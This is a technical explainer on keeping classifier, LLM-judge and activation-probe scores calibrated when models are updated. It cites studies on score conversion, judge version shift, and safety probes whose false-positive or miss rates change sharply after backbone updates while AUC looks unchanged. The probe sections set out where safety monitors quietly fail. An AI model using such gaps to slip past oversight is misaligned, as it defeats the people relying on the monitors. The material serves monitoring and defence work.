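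If the old scores were miscalibrated, converting the new scores to true probabilities can change which tickets are flagged. Suppose a downstream rule flags tickets at 0.7, but only half of the tickets that the old version scored at 0.7 were urgent. After the conversion, those tickets get 0.5 and are no longer flagged. To preserve the old behaviour, the company has to fit a calibration curve for each version, convert the new score to a probability with the new version's curve, and then use the old version's curve to find the old score for that probability. This reproduces the old version's miscalibration, so the existing thresholds still work.

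### Matching the old score distribution

Quantile matching needs no labels. It gives each new score the old score that had the same rank:

h(s) = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

Each new score is converted to the old score that had the same share of scores above it. If 18% of new scores are above 0.74, and 18% of old scores were above 0.6, then 0.74 becomes 0.6. *Systems and methods for calibrating a machine learning model* (Beppu, Burnim and colleagues, 2019), a Sift Science patent, describes a procedure of this kind for fitting the scores of a new threat-detection model to the distribution of the model it replaces.

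The method preserves the flagged share at every threshold, so in the ticket example, staff would go back to receiving 1,800 tickets a day. The method doesn't preserve the error rates. If the new version ranks tickets worse than the old one, the number of flagged tickets stays the same but fewer of them are urgent. The method is also imprecise at the extremes, because only about 10 of 10,000 tickets lie in the top 0.1%.

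A more serious problem arises when the two sets of scores come from different periods. Suppose the company matches this week's live scores to last month's, and the share of urgent tickets has meanwhile doubled to 20%. The old version would have flagged 2,600 tickets a day, including 1,800 of the 2,000 urgent ones. Quantile matching treats the whole rise as an effect of the new model and cuts the number of flagged tickets back to last month's 1,800 a day. If 80% of those are urgent, staff see 1,440 urgent tickets and miss 560, instead of 200. The usual monitors would not detect the rise in urgent tickets, because the population stability index compares the same two distributions that the matching has just made equal.

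The company can avoid this by fitting the conversion to a paired run, where a surge in urgent tickets affects both score distributions. It should then freeze the conversion, because refitting it weekly to the original distribution would bring the problem back. If only one version is still available, the company can at least estimate the class mix with a newly measured confusion matrix to see whether urgent tickets have become more common.

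Storing the raw scores also helps. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes a platform that grades trading strategies on a frozen quantile scale. The platform stores each raw score and converts it only for display, so recalibrating the scale doesn't require rewriting old results. Displayed scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the scale.

### A fixed scale of false-positive rates

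In security, attacks change quickly while ordinary traffic stays fairly stable, so teams retrain their detectors often. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes keeping the false-positive rate at every score the same from one model version to the next. Correcting a single threshold is not enough, because one system might block requests above one threshold, raise an alert above a lower one and log everything above a third.

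The false-positive rate depends only on benign cases, such as harmless requests or routine tickets. A surge in urgent tickets would therefore still raise the flagged share, as it should. Berlin's method fits each new version to the same scale in five steps:

1. Run the new version on a large set of benign cases and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Estimate the false-positive rate at each score. If 50 of 50,000 benign cases score at or above some value, the rate there is about 0.1%. A small correction lowers this to 0.0994%, because choosing a threshold from the sample makes the simple estimate slightly too high.
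3. Connect these points into a curve that gives the score threshold for any false-positive rate.
4. Look up about 10,000 rates on the fixed scale, where 0.3 always stands for 1%, 0.5 for 0.1% and 0.7 for 0.01%. Each rate now has both a threshold on the new version's own scale and a converted score.
5. Connect those pairs into a second curve, from the version's own scores to converted ones, and ship it with the model.

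Between the fixed points, the scale is linear in the logarithm of the rate, so a false-positive rate of 0.3% corresponds to a converted score of about 0.40. The file that holds the second curve was under 200 kilobytes even after fitting to 10 million cases. The team repeats the steps with the same fixed scale when it retrains the detector, so a downstream rule that blocks at 0.5 can stay as it is. Operators could reset the threshold of a safety probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal state) in a similar way.

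The number of benign cases determines how accurate this can be. If the true rate is p, the 95% interval around an estimate from n cases extends about 2√(p/n) on either side. To keep that within a fraction r of p, set 2√(p/n) = rp, which gives:

n = 4/(r²p)

Estimating a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 25% takes n = 4/(0.25² × 0.001) = 64,000 benign cases. The true rate is then probably between 0.075% and 0.125%. Equivalently, np, the expected number of benign cases above the threshold, must be 4/r². For 25% precision that is always 64 cases, so a lower false-alarm rate takes more traffic to produce them.

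Berlin tested the method on a public dataset of 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. He trained a simple detector (logistic regression), fitted the scale to 59,706 legitimate transactions, and measured the false-positive rates on 139,315 others:

| Converted score | Intended false-positive rate | Benign cases needed for 25% precision | Rate on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
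| 0.10 | 10% | 640 | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 6,400 | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 64,000 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 640,000 | 0.0093% |

The relative error was at most 2.3% for false-alarm rates down to 0.1%, and 7.2% at 0.01%. The thresholds for those last two rates were 0.0207 and 0.9993 on the detector's own scale, so an operator would have learned little about false alarms from its raw scores.

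The small errors at the lowest rates are partly due to luck. By Berlin's rule, 59,706 cases give a precision of about 26% at a rate of 0.1% and 82% at 0.01%. The last figure in the table is based on 13 held-out transactions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test also used only one dataset, one detector and one split of the data. Berlin never replaced the detector with a retrained version, so the experiment shows that the scale is accurate for one release but doesn't directly test whether it stays stable across several.

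The method needs only benign cases, but someone has to know that they are benign. In the card data, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, and the detector catches 83% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore flags about 0.24% of all transactions, and more than half of those are fraud. An operator who treated all traffic as benign would set the threshold much too high. For support tickets, where a tenth of the traffic is urgent, the company needs labelled routine tickets. The 500 in its reference set are almost enough to keep a 10% false-positive rate within 25% of its target, but far too few for a rate of 0.1%.

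A fixed scale preserves the false-positive rate at each threshold, but not the true-positive rate. A worse detector would fit the same scale and catch fewer attacks at every threshold, so Berlin recommends comparing the versions' true-positive rates separately. The benign reference cases must also still resemble current ones. No threshold can separate cases with identical scores. Berlin chose logistic regression over boosted trees, a more powerful classifier, partly because the boosted trees' highest scores bunched together on this data, which prevented them from measuring false-positive rates much below 0.1%.

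### When no conversion can work

All these methods assume that the two versions rank cases in roughly the same order, but the company's paired run shows that its versions do not. If the new scores were a strictly increasing function of the old ones, one version would flag every ticket that the other flagged, whatever the thresholds. But only the new version flagged 1,100 of the tickets, and only the old version flagged another 300. If the company raises the new version's threshold until it flags 1,800 tickets again, it will still miss those 300 and will flag at least 300 that the old version did not. At least 600 tickets a day will therefore get a different decision, and no strictly increasing conversion of the scores can prevent this.

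Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, set out when a conversion exists. They studied language-model judges, which are models that score other work, in this case proposals for machine-learning research. They describe a judge's score as:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w say how much each criterion counts, b moves all the results up or down, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. Suppose the old judge weights soundness and novelty equally, while the new one gives novelty three times as much weight:

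| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A and B have changed places, so no increasing conversion can turn the old scores into the new ones. A and C had the same old score but now have different ones, so no function of the old score could predict both. Zhang and Yang prove that an increasing conversion exists if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones. If the weights are not proportional and the proposals are varied enough, some pairs must change order.

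Calibration can fail in three ways. If b changes, the origin moves and every score shifts, but the order stays the same, so the operator can recalibrate. If the weights change the order, the operator has to rescore the old cases with the new judge or keep the old judge. If g becomes nearly flat, the scores lose resolution and different proposals get the same score. The operator shouldn't deploy the new judge in that case, because no conversion can recover distinctions that its scores don't contain.

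This simplified model relies on z, which nobody can observe, and assumes that both versions assess each criterion in the same way. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the judges' written reasons. When scores moved by a point or more, the new Gemma and Mistral judges usually cited different defects from the old ones. Such differences make a simple conversion even less likely to work.

### Three replaced judges

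Zhang and Yang had the old and new versions of three open-weight models judge 348 proposals adapted from conference submissions. They fixed the weights, prompts and main analyses in advance. Forty-eight of the proposals were "anchors", including 12 with known flaws and 12 without. In the table, the results for how well each judge separated clean from flawed proposals come from the anchors, and all other results come from the remaining proposals. Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) is 1 if two judges order every pair the same way and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

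| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean score, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation of clean and flawed, old and new | 1.88, 3.17 | 1.00, 3.92 | 0.73, 0.24 |
| Rank agreement | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |

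The two clear shifts were towards leniency, although developers often assume that newer judges are stricter. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes about each proposal barely narrowed the gaps, so differences in knowledge alone don't explain them.

Qwen's scoring mainly shifted as a whole, becoming more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike. A correction fitted to 80 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about 81% of the average gap. Individual scores were much harder to correct. Even a linear conversion fitted to all the proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how much each proposal's score changed.

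The Gemma update changed how the judge orders proposals. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 standard deviations on those they had rated highest. These changes almost cancel out in the average. They also look like an improvement, because the new Gemma agreed with the reviewers' soundness ratings better than any of the other five judges did. Converting its scores to match the old pattern would discard part of that improvement.

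The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals than the old one, giving 93% of them the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects separated clean from flawed proposals better than the old version's did, so the failure was in converting the assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same version did not give nearly uniform scores to computer code. A pipeline that read only the scores would have kept running even though they carried almost no information.

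Language-model judges vary between runs, so the update did not cause all of the 59% turnover. When the old Mistral was run twice, the second run replaced 38% of the first run's selection. After allowing for this variation, the update accounted for about 14 percentage points of turnover for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. The same analysis put total turnover for the three swaps at between 34% and 52%. The higher figure for Mistral probably depends on how the first analysis chose among the many tied proposals.

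Zhang and Yang also tested several conversions directly. They fitted each one to 40 anchors and used it to predict the new judge's scores from the old ones on the remaining proposals. The table gives the average error in points:

| Conversion | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 1.011 | 0.631 |
| Linear | 0.811 | 1.203 | 0.164 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.853 | 1.367 | 0.095 |
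| Quantile matching | 0.872 | 1.329 | 0.062 |

For Qwen, the linear conversion helped slightly, while isotonic regression and quantile matching did worse than no conversion. For Gemma, all three made the predictions worse. Mistral had the lowest error, but only because it was a broken judge that nearly always gave the same score, which is easy to predict. A team that looked only at the error would wrongly conclude that the conversion had worked best for Mistral.

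Conversions can still be useful when old and new scores appear in the same ranking. Zhang and Yang ran a simulation with Qwen in which a team could rescore only some of its proposals. Converting the remaining old scores by isotonic regression brought the selection closer to the one full rescoring would have produced, raising F1, a measure of overlap, from 0.777 to 0.833. If every score comes from the same version, an increasing conversion can't change which proposals are in the top 30%.

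A few months earlier, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pointed out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a new judge's accuracy alone can't show why its results differ. The judge may be more capable, differently biased or better at some kinds of question, or the software may read its answers differently. They compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets, mostly by asking which of two answers was better. Only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one brought a clear gain, and only on two datasets, with accuracy on one rising from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine comparisons between adjacent MiniMax releases showed a significant difference.

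That result doesn't rule out negative flips, because equal numbers of new errors and new corrections cancel out in the test. Zhang and Yang add that comparing accuracy would miss a collapse like Mistral's. But Yang and colleagues report problems that converting scores can't fix. The newest MiniMax judge still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. In another experiment, where judges debated each other, the software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A. Nobody had logged how often this happened, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the change in verdicts came from the debate.

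### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls to the judges. The operator has the old and new versions score a set of anchors from the pipeline's own field, including some known to be good and some known to be flawed, and then asks three questions in order:

1. Have the scores collapsed? If more than half of them have the same value, or the clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, withhold the new judge.
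2. Has the order changed by more than it does when the same version runs twice? If so, rescore the old cases or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions fall on different sides of the pipeline's threshold for more than 10% of the anchors? If so, recalibrate.

They then applied the limits for the first and third questions to two swaps of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, and the two disagreed about accepting 12.5% of the anchors. The audit recommended recalibrating. On 220 other proposals, the disagreement was 33%, and a conversion fitted to the anchors by isotonic regression reduced it to 19%. The recommendation was right, but more than half of the disagreement remained. The audit also recommended recalibrating for the other swap, from DeepSeek's flash model to its pro model, but the researchers did not test that recommendation on more proposals.

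The second question fits these results less well. Taken literally, it would have required rescoring for both Qwen and GPT, because in both cases the old and new versions agreed with each other less than repeated runs of either version did. An update often shifts the origin and changes the order together, and the operator has to judge how much reordering the pipeline can tolerate.

Zhang and Yang call the limits a proposal because they set them after seeing much of the data. The two hosted swaps test the diagnosis, but not whether every recommended action helps, and nobody has yet tried the audit on a working pipeline that switches to a different family of models. When the researchers resampled the anchors, the separation check by itself caught the collapsed Mistral judge only about half the time, while the share of identical scores was far beyond its limit. About 24 well-chosen anchors were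 enough for judges that worked normally, but results close to a limit need a larger test.

Anchors can also misrepresent the cases that the pipeline receives. Gemma's shift was almost three times as large on the anchors as on the other proposals, while GPT's was about 40% smaller. An audit in one field is weak evidence about another, as Mistral's normal behaviour on computer code shows. A company that uses one judge for both ticket replies and refund decisions would therefore need a separate set of anchors for each.

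## Safety probes that read an updated model's internals

A safety probe reads a language model's internal activations, which the model's developers never designed as an output, unlike the scores that classifiers and judges are built to produce for other systems.

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Harmful requests tend to produce different activations from harmless ones, so developers can train a small classifier, the probe, to tell them apart. Most probes are linear:

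score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, often averaged over the request's tokens. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight from w, then adds up the results and a constant b to get a score. It flags the request if the score reaches a threshold.

Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model already produces. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge each request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini.

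When developers update the language model, the probe's weights and threshold stay the same but its input changes. Suppose a probe reads only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5.5. A harmless request that produces activations of 3 and 1 scores 5. If an update changes the activations to 3.2 and 0.6, the score rises to 5.8 and the probe flags the request. The new model may answer the request just as well as the old one, because training rewards good text and doesn't keep the activations the same.

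If the new model has a different number of activations per layer, the probe fails with an error. If the number is the same, the probe keeps producing scores, even if they are meaningless. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose layers have the same width. On questions about trivia and safety, the probes did no better than chance.

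### Compression and fine-tuning

Ordinary updates change a model much less than switching to another developer's model does. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them after five kinds of compression and seven kinds of fine-tuning. The probes covered four topics at six layers, with five for each topic and layer, trained on different samples of the data. This gave 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, topic, update, layer and probe.

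| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a compressed model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The gap between compression and fine-tuning is too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages may not apply to other models. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only seven updates to two models. Three of those updates are merged versions of three others and damaged almost exactly the same cells as the originals.

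The topics also differed widely. The last column below gives the median change in true-positive rate when each version's threshold is set to give 1% false positives.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Change in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
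| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

These rates include the compressed models, which had only about 16 large drops in total. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the cells for personal information had a large drop. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tunings trained the model to remove personal information from text.

The refusal probes held up well even after safety fine-tuning, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage the probe for it. But this result may not be reliable either. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on the same prompt set, XSTest, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 refusal examples, and the probes' AUC fell by about 0.05 to 0.08. Another kind of probe, which uses the angles between a request's activations and those of stored examples, lost at most 0.012.

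The information the probes need usually survives fine-tuning. In 42 cells that Duan examined, training a new probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Most of this harm is therefore not a self-defeating improvement, because retraining the downstream probe removes it.

### Realigning the activations

Retraining a probe takes labelled examples. Duan also tried activation realignment, which needs none:

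1. Send the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and store both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map that turns each prompt's new activations into something close to its old ones.
3. Apply the map to the new model's activations before they reach the old probe.

This applies calibration transfer to the probe's input instead of its score. All probes that read the same layer can share one map.

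Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The probe needed no repair in 105, and realignment repaired the other 111. For example, the probes for personal information returned to their typical pre-update AUC of about 0.86. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on pairing each prompt with itself.

A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 and recovered to 0.71 would pass. The typical recovery was far better, but the rule doesn't test whether the probe's old threshold still works.

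### Fifteen times the false alarms with almost the same AUC

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested the threshold directly. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. They did this for 16 updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated two of them on a second dataset, which gave 18 cells. Six of the cells show the range of results:

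| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | True-positive rate, old and new | AUC, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
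| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over many random splits of the prompts, so it differs from 15.12 ÷ 1.01.) With 10,000 benign requests a day, false alarms would rise from about 100 to about 1,500. Yet AUC fell by only 0.0058, the largest AUC change in any of the 18 cells.

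The failure in the last row may be more dangerous. After the update, the probe missed 63.5% of harmful prompts, up from 26.2%. It also raised far fewer false alarms, so an operator who relied on complaints from wrongly blocked users might think the probe had improved.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. Eight of the nine cells in the first phase had one of these large changes, compared with three of nine in the second. The first phase mostly replaced base models, trained only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The second mostly updated models that already followed instructions. But the researchers also chose the updates and formatted the prompts differently in the two phases, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

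The results also depend on the probe's design and the target false-positive rate. In the second phase, the probes normally averaged the activations over the user's message. When they instead read only the last position in the prompt, none of the nine updates doubled the false-positive rate, and the Llama-3-Instruct update more than halved it. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, only six of the 18 cells had a large change. Shire and Kim assume that an operator replaces the model and leaves the probe and threshold alone, but they do not show that any company has done so.

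Tsatsos (2026) found a similar pattern in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which judged probes mainly by AUC. The study moved probes from four base models to two successors of each, and AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on successors trained on another model's reasoning.

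### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

A calculation with normally distributed scores shows how the false-positive rate can change so much while AUC stays the same. If scores are scaled so that the old benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign requests.

If an update raises every score by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new benign mean. A normal distribution has 3.4% of its values above that point, so the false-positive rate more than triples.

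If the standard deviation of the benign scores also grows by a fifth, to 1.2, the threshold is 1.83/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, and 6.4% of benign requests reach it.

The table adds harmful requests, whose old scores average 2 and have the same spread as the benign ones. The update stretches all scores by a fifth around the old benign mean, then shifts them:

| Change to the scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUC |
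|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| Stretched by a fifth | 2.6% | 52% | 0.92 |
| Stretched by a fifth, then up by 0.5 | 6.4% | 68% | 0.92 |
| Down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 20% | 0.92 |

AUC is identical in every row because neither change alters the order of the scores.

Shire and Kim tested whether shifts and stretches explain what happens to real probes. Their two-moment model converts each old benign score into a modelled new one:

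modelled score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The model then counts how many modelled scores reach the old threshold. Because it uses the real old scores, they need not be normally distributed.

The two-moment model matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 second-phase cells, which covered several layers per update. Shifting the scores without stretching them did so in 73.0%. Many of those cells had barely changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed more, the two-moment model matched 77.3% and the shift alone matched 40.9%. The two-moment model explains a change after the fact, because it calculates the false-positive rate for a set of prompts from those prompts' new scores.

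### Checks that need no new labels

An operator can turn this calculation into a test by using stored benign prompts, such as those that originally set the threshold. The operator sends them through the new model, finds the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimates the false-positive rate from a normal curve. The rate-estimate check compares this with the same estimate for the old model:

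estimated ratio = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) ÷ P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

T is the threshold and Z is a standard normal variable. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, the shift and stretch give a ratio of 6.4.

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 cells from the first phase, again with many layers per update. They counted a cell as damaged if its false-positive rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. On average, about 103 cells met this definition.

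| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUC fell by 0.05 or more, or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Rate estimate from stored benign prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on their scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUC rule, which uses two of Duan's criteria, flagged only two cells. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found the most damage but also raised false alarms on nearly half of the undamaged cells. It responds to any difference between the old and new scores, including changes far below the threshold that affect no decisions.

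Counting the prompts above the threshold is simpler than the rate estimate and worked about as well. But only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach a 1% threshold, so the count varies a lot by chance. The rate estimate uses all 1,000 scores but can be wrong if the highest scores don't follow a normal curve.

These results come from updates that often caused damage. If only 5% of updates did, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce 46 correct and 97 false alarms per 1,000 updates for the rate estimate, and 48 correct and 434 false for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The rate estimate's advantage would be larger, but most of its alarms would still be false.

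Comparing the two models' activations is not a good substitute for these checks. The update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B tripled the false-positive rate, yet a standard similarity measure, on which 1 is a perfect match, was at least 0.993 at every layer. Tsatsos measured how far each update rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The angle was between 17 and 35 degrees and had no clear relation to the change in AUC. This is possible because a linear probe's score doesn't change when activations move at right angles to its weights.

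### Why the two studies disagree about realignment

Realignment repaired every probe that needed it in Duan's study, but Shire and Kim found that it often left the threshold in the wrong place. They tested two kinds of map on their 18 cells and on nine fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Ridge regression can stretch and shrink the activations as well as rotate them. An orthogonal Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect them, so it preserves the distances between prompts.

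The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases after ridge realignment, and in 13 of them after Procrustes realignment. Yet AUC passed the test adapted from Duan's criteria in every case.

The studies judge repair differently, so both results can be right. Many of Duan's probes had lost AUC, and realignment restored it. Shire and Kim's probes had kept their AUC, so by that measure they needed no repair. The false-positive rate depends on where the realigned scores fall relative to the threshold. If realignment restored the order of the scores perfectly but left them all 0.3 standard deviations too high, a threshold set to flag 1% of benign requests would flag 2.1%. If the scores were centred correctly but their spread was 10% too small, it would flag 0.5%.

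AUC fell by a median of about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's fine-tuned models, compared with 0.037 for LoRA in Duan's study. The reason for the larger drop is unclear, but the studies used different models, prompts and training data.

The choice of map also affects AUC. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from four families, fitting each map on 600 unlabelled sentences. Ridge regression matched the activations more closely, but Procrustes maps gave a higher AUC on all four main tasks. Ridge regression gets its close fit partly by shrinking directions in which ordinary text varies little, and a probe may depend on those directions. This shrinkage might also explain why ridge maps disturbed Shire and Kim's thresholds more often, but Shire and Kim's tests of that explanation gave mixed results.

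### Resetting the threshold

A more direct way to correct the false-positive rate is to keep the probe and choose a new threshold. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score at or above it. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is usually the tenth-highest score. This is the single-threshold version of Berlin's method for calibrating a whole range of scores.

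In the nine first-phase cells, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%. These are averages over many random splits of the prompts, but an operator has only one split. By Berlin's rule, ten prompts above the threshold determine the rate only to within about 63%, so the true rate after one reset could be from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 5,000 stored prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

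Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old true-positive rate. Before the Mistral update that produced 15 times the false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. After the update, it caught 79.1% with the old threshold and 35.1% with the new one. On the second dataset, the rate fell from 71.3% before the same update to 62.6% after the update and reset. For the other first-phase updates, the rate after the reset was close to the original or higher. A reset helps less when the update has damaged the ranking. Duan's table of topics shows losses of up to 11.7 points even with a threshold chosen for the new model. The operator should therefore also run stored harmful prompts through the new model and check how many the probe catches.

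The benign prompts used to set a probe's threshold must resemble the requests that the probe will receive. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts from one dataset, but it flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A probe trained on the new model itself flagged 27%, so the mismatch would have caused false alarms even without a model change. When they set the threshold on some of XSTest's safe prompts and tested it on the rest, the rate was close to 5%.

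The prompts must also all be benign, and only trusted people should be able to add to them. Ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 could fill the entire top 1%, and the probe would then miss most harmful requests at the new threshold.

Quantile matching on unlabelled live traffic is a risky replacement for a reference set. When Shire and Kim tried it with harmful requests rising from 1% to 5% of traffic, the probe detected only 21% to 32% of the harmful requests.

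Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe on the updated model if the labelled prompts that trained the old one still exist. This takes little compute and usually works better than realigning the old probe, which they see as a fallback for when someone has deleted the training data or can't share it. A new probe has its own scale of scores, so the operator still needs benign prompts to set its threshold.

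## Finding which component caused a failure

An operator can know that a pipeline has become worse without knowing which change caused it. Suppose the support company replaces its ticket classifier and its reply-drafting model in the same week, and the share of tickets that the whole pipeline handles correctly falls from 90% to 78%. Rolling back both models would undo the damage, but also any improvements they brought. The company first needs to know how much of the 12-point fall comes from each model.

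### Replaying every combination of versions

If the old versions still run, the company can replay logged tickets through every combination of old and new:

| | Old drafting model | New drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 90% | 89% |
| New classifier | 84% | 78% |

This is a paired run with four combinations instead of two versions.

The new classifier alone causes a 6-point drop, and the new drafting model alone causes a 1-point drop. Together, these explain only 7 of the 12 points lost. The other 5 are an interaction, a loss that occurs only when both models are new. For example, the new classifier might send the drafting model some refund disputes that used to go to staff. The old drafting model answers many of these well, but the new one answers them badly. With the old classifier, this weakness hardly matters because the drafting model rarely receives a refund dispute.

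The loss that each model causes depends on which one the company replaces first. Replacing the classifier costs 6 points if the drafting model is still old (90% to 84%) and 11 if it is already new (89% to 78%). For the drafting model, the figures are 1 and 6. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages over all possible orders:

classifier: (6 + 11)/2 = 8.5 points

drafting model: (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 points

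With n changed components, the share of component j is:

φⱼ = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)] / (n × C(n − 1, |T|))

Here T runs over every set of the other components, including the empty set, and v(T) is the fall in success when only the components in T are new. C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of those sets that are the same size as T. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) lists the properties that together determine this formula uniquely. Two of them are that the shares add up to the total fall in success and that a component that never makes a difference gets a share of zero.

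The formula splits the 5-point interaction evenly, 2.5 points to each model. The even split is a convention, because this part of the loss occurs only when both models are updated. Each model's share also differs from what rolling it back would recover. Rolling back only the classifier would recover 11 points, and rolling back only the drafting model would recover 6. These add up to 17, which is 5 more than the total loss, because either rollback removes the whole interaction. A company that wants to roll back one model should therefore use the table of combinations to choose.

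Interactions are also harder to measure than the total change. If each of the four success rates came from a separate sample of 1,000 tickets, the standard error would be about 1.6 points for the 12-point fall and 2.2 points for the 5-point interaction, so the interaction would be barely distinguishable from chance. Using the same tickets for all four combinations usually reduces these errors.

The number of combinations doubles with each changed component, so ten changes give 1,024. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares Shapley values with a sequential method, which changes the components one at a time in causal order and needs only about one estimate per component. Starting upstream, the sequential method would assign 6 points to the classifier and 6 to the drafting model. The reverse order would assign 11 and 1. The sequential method does not account for this dependence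 on order.

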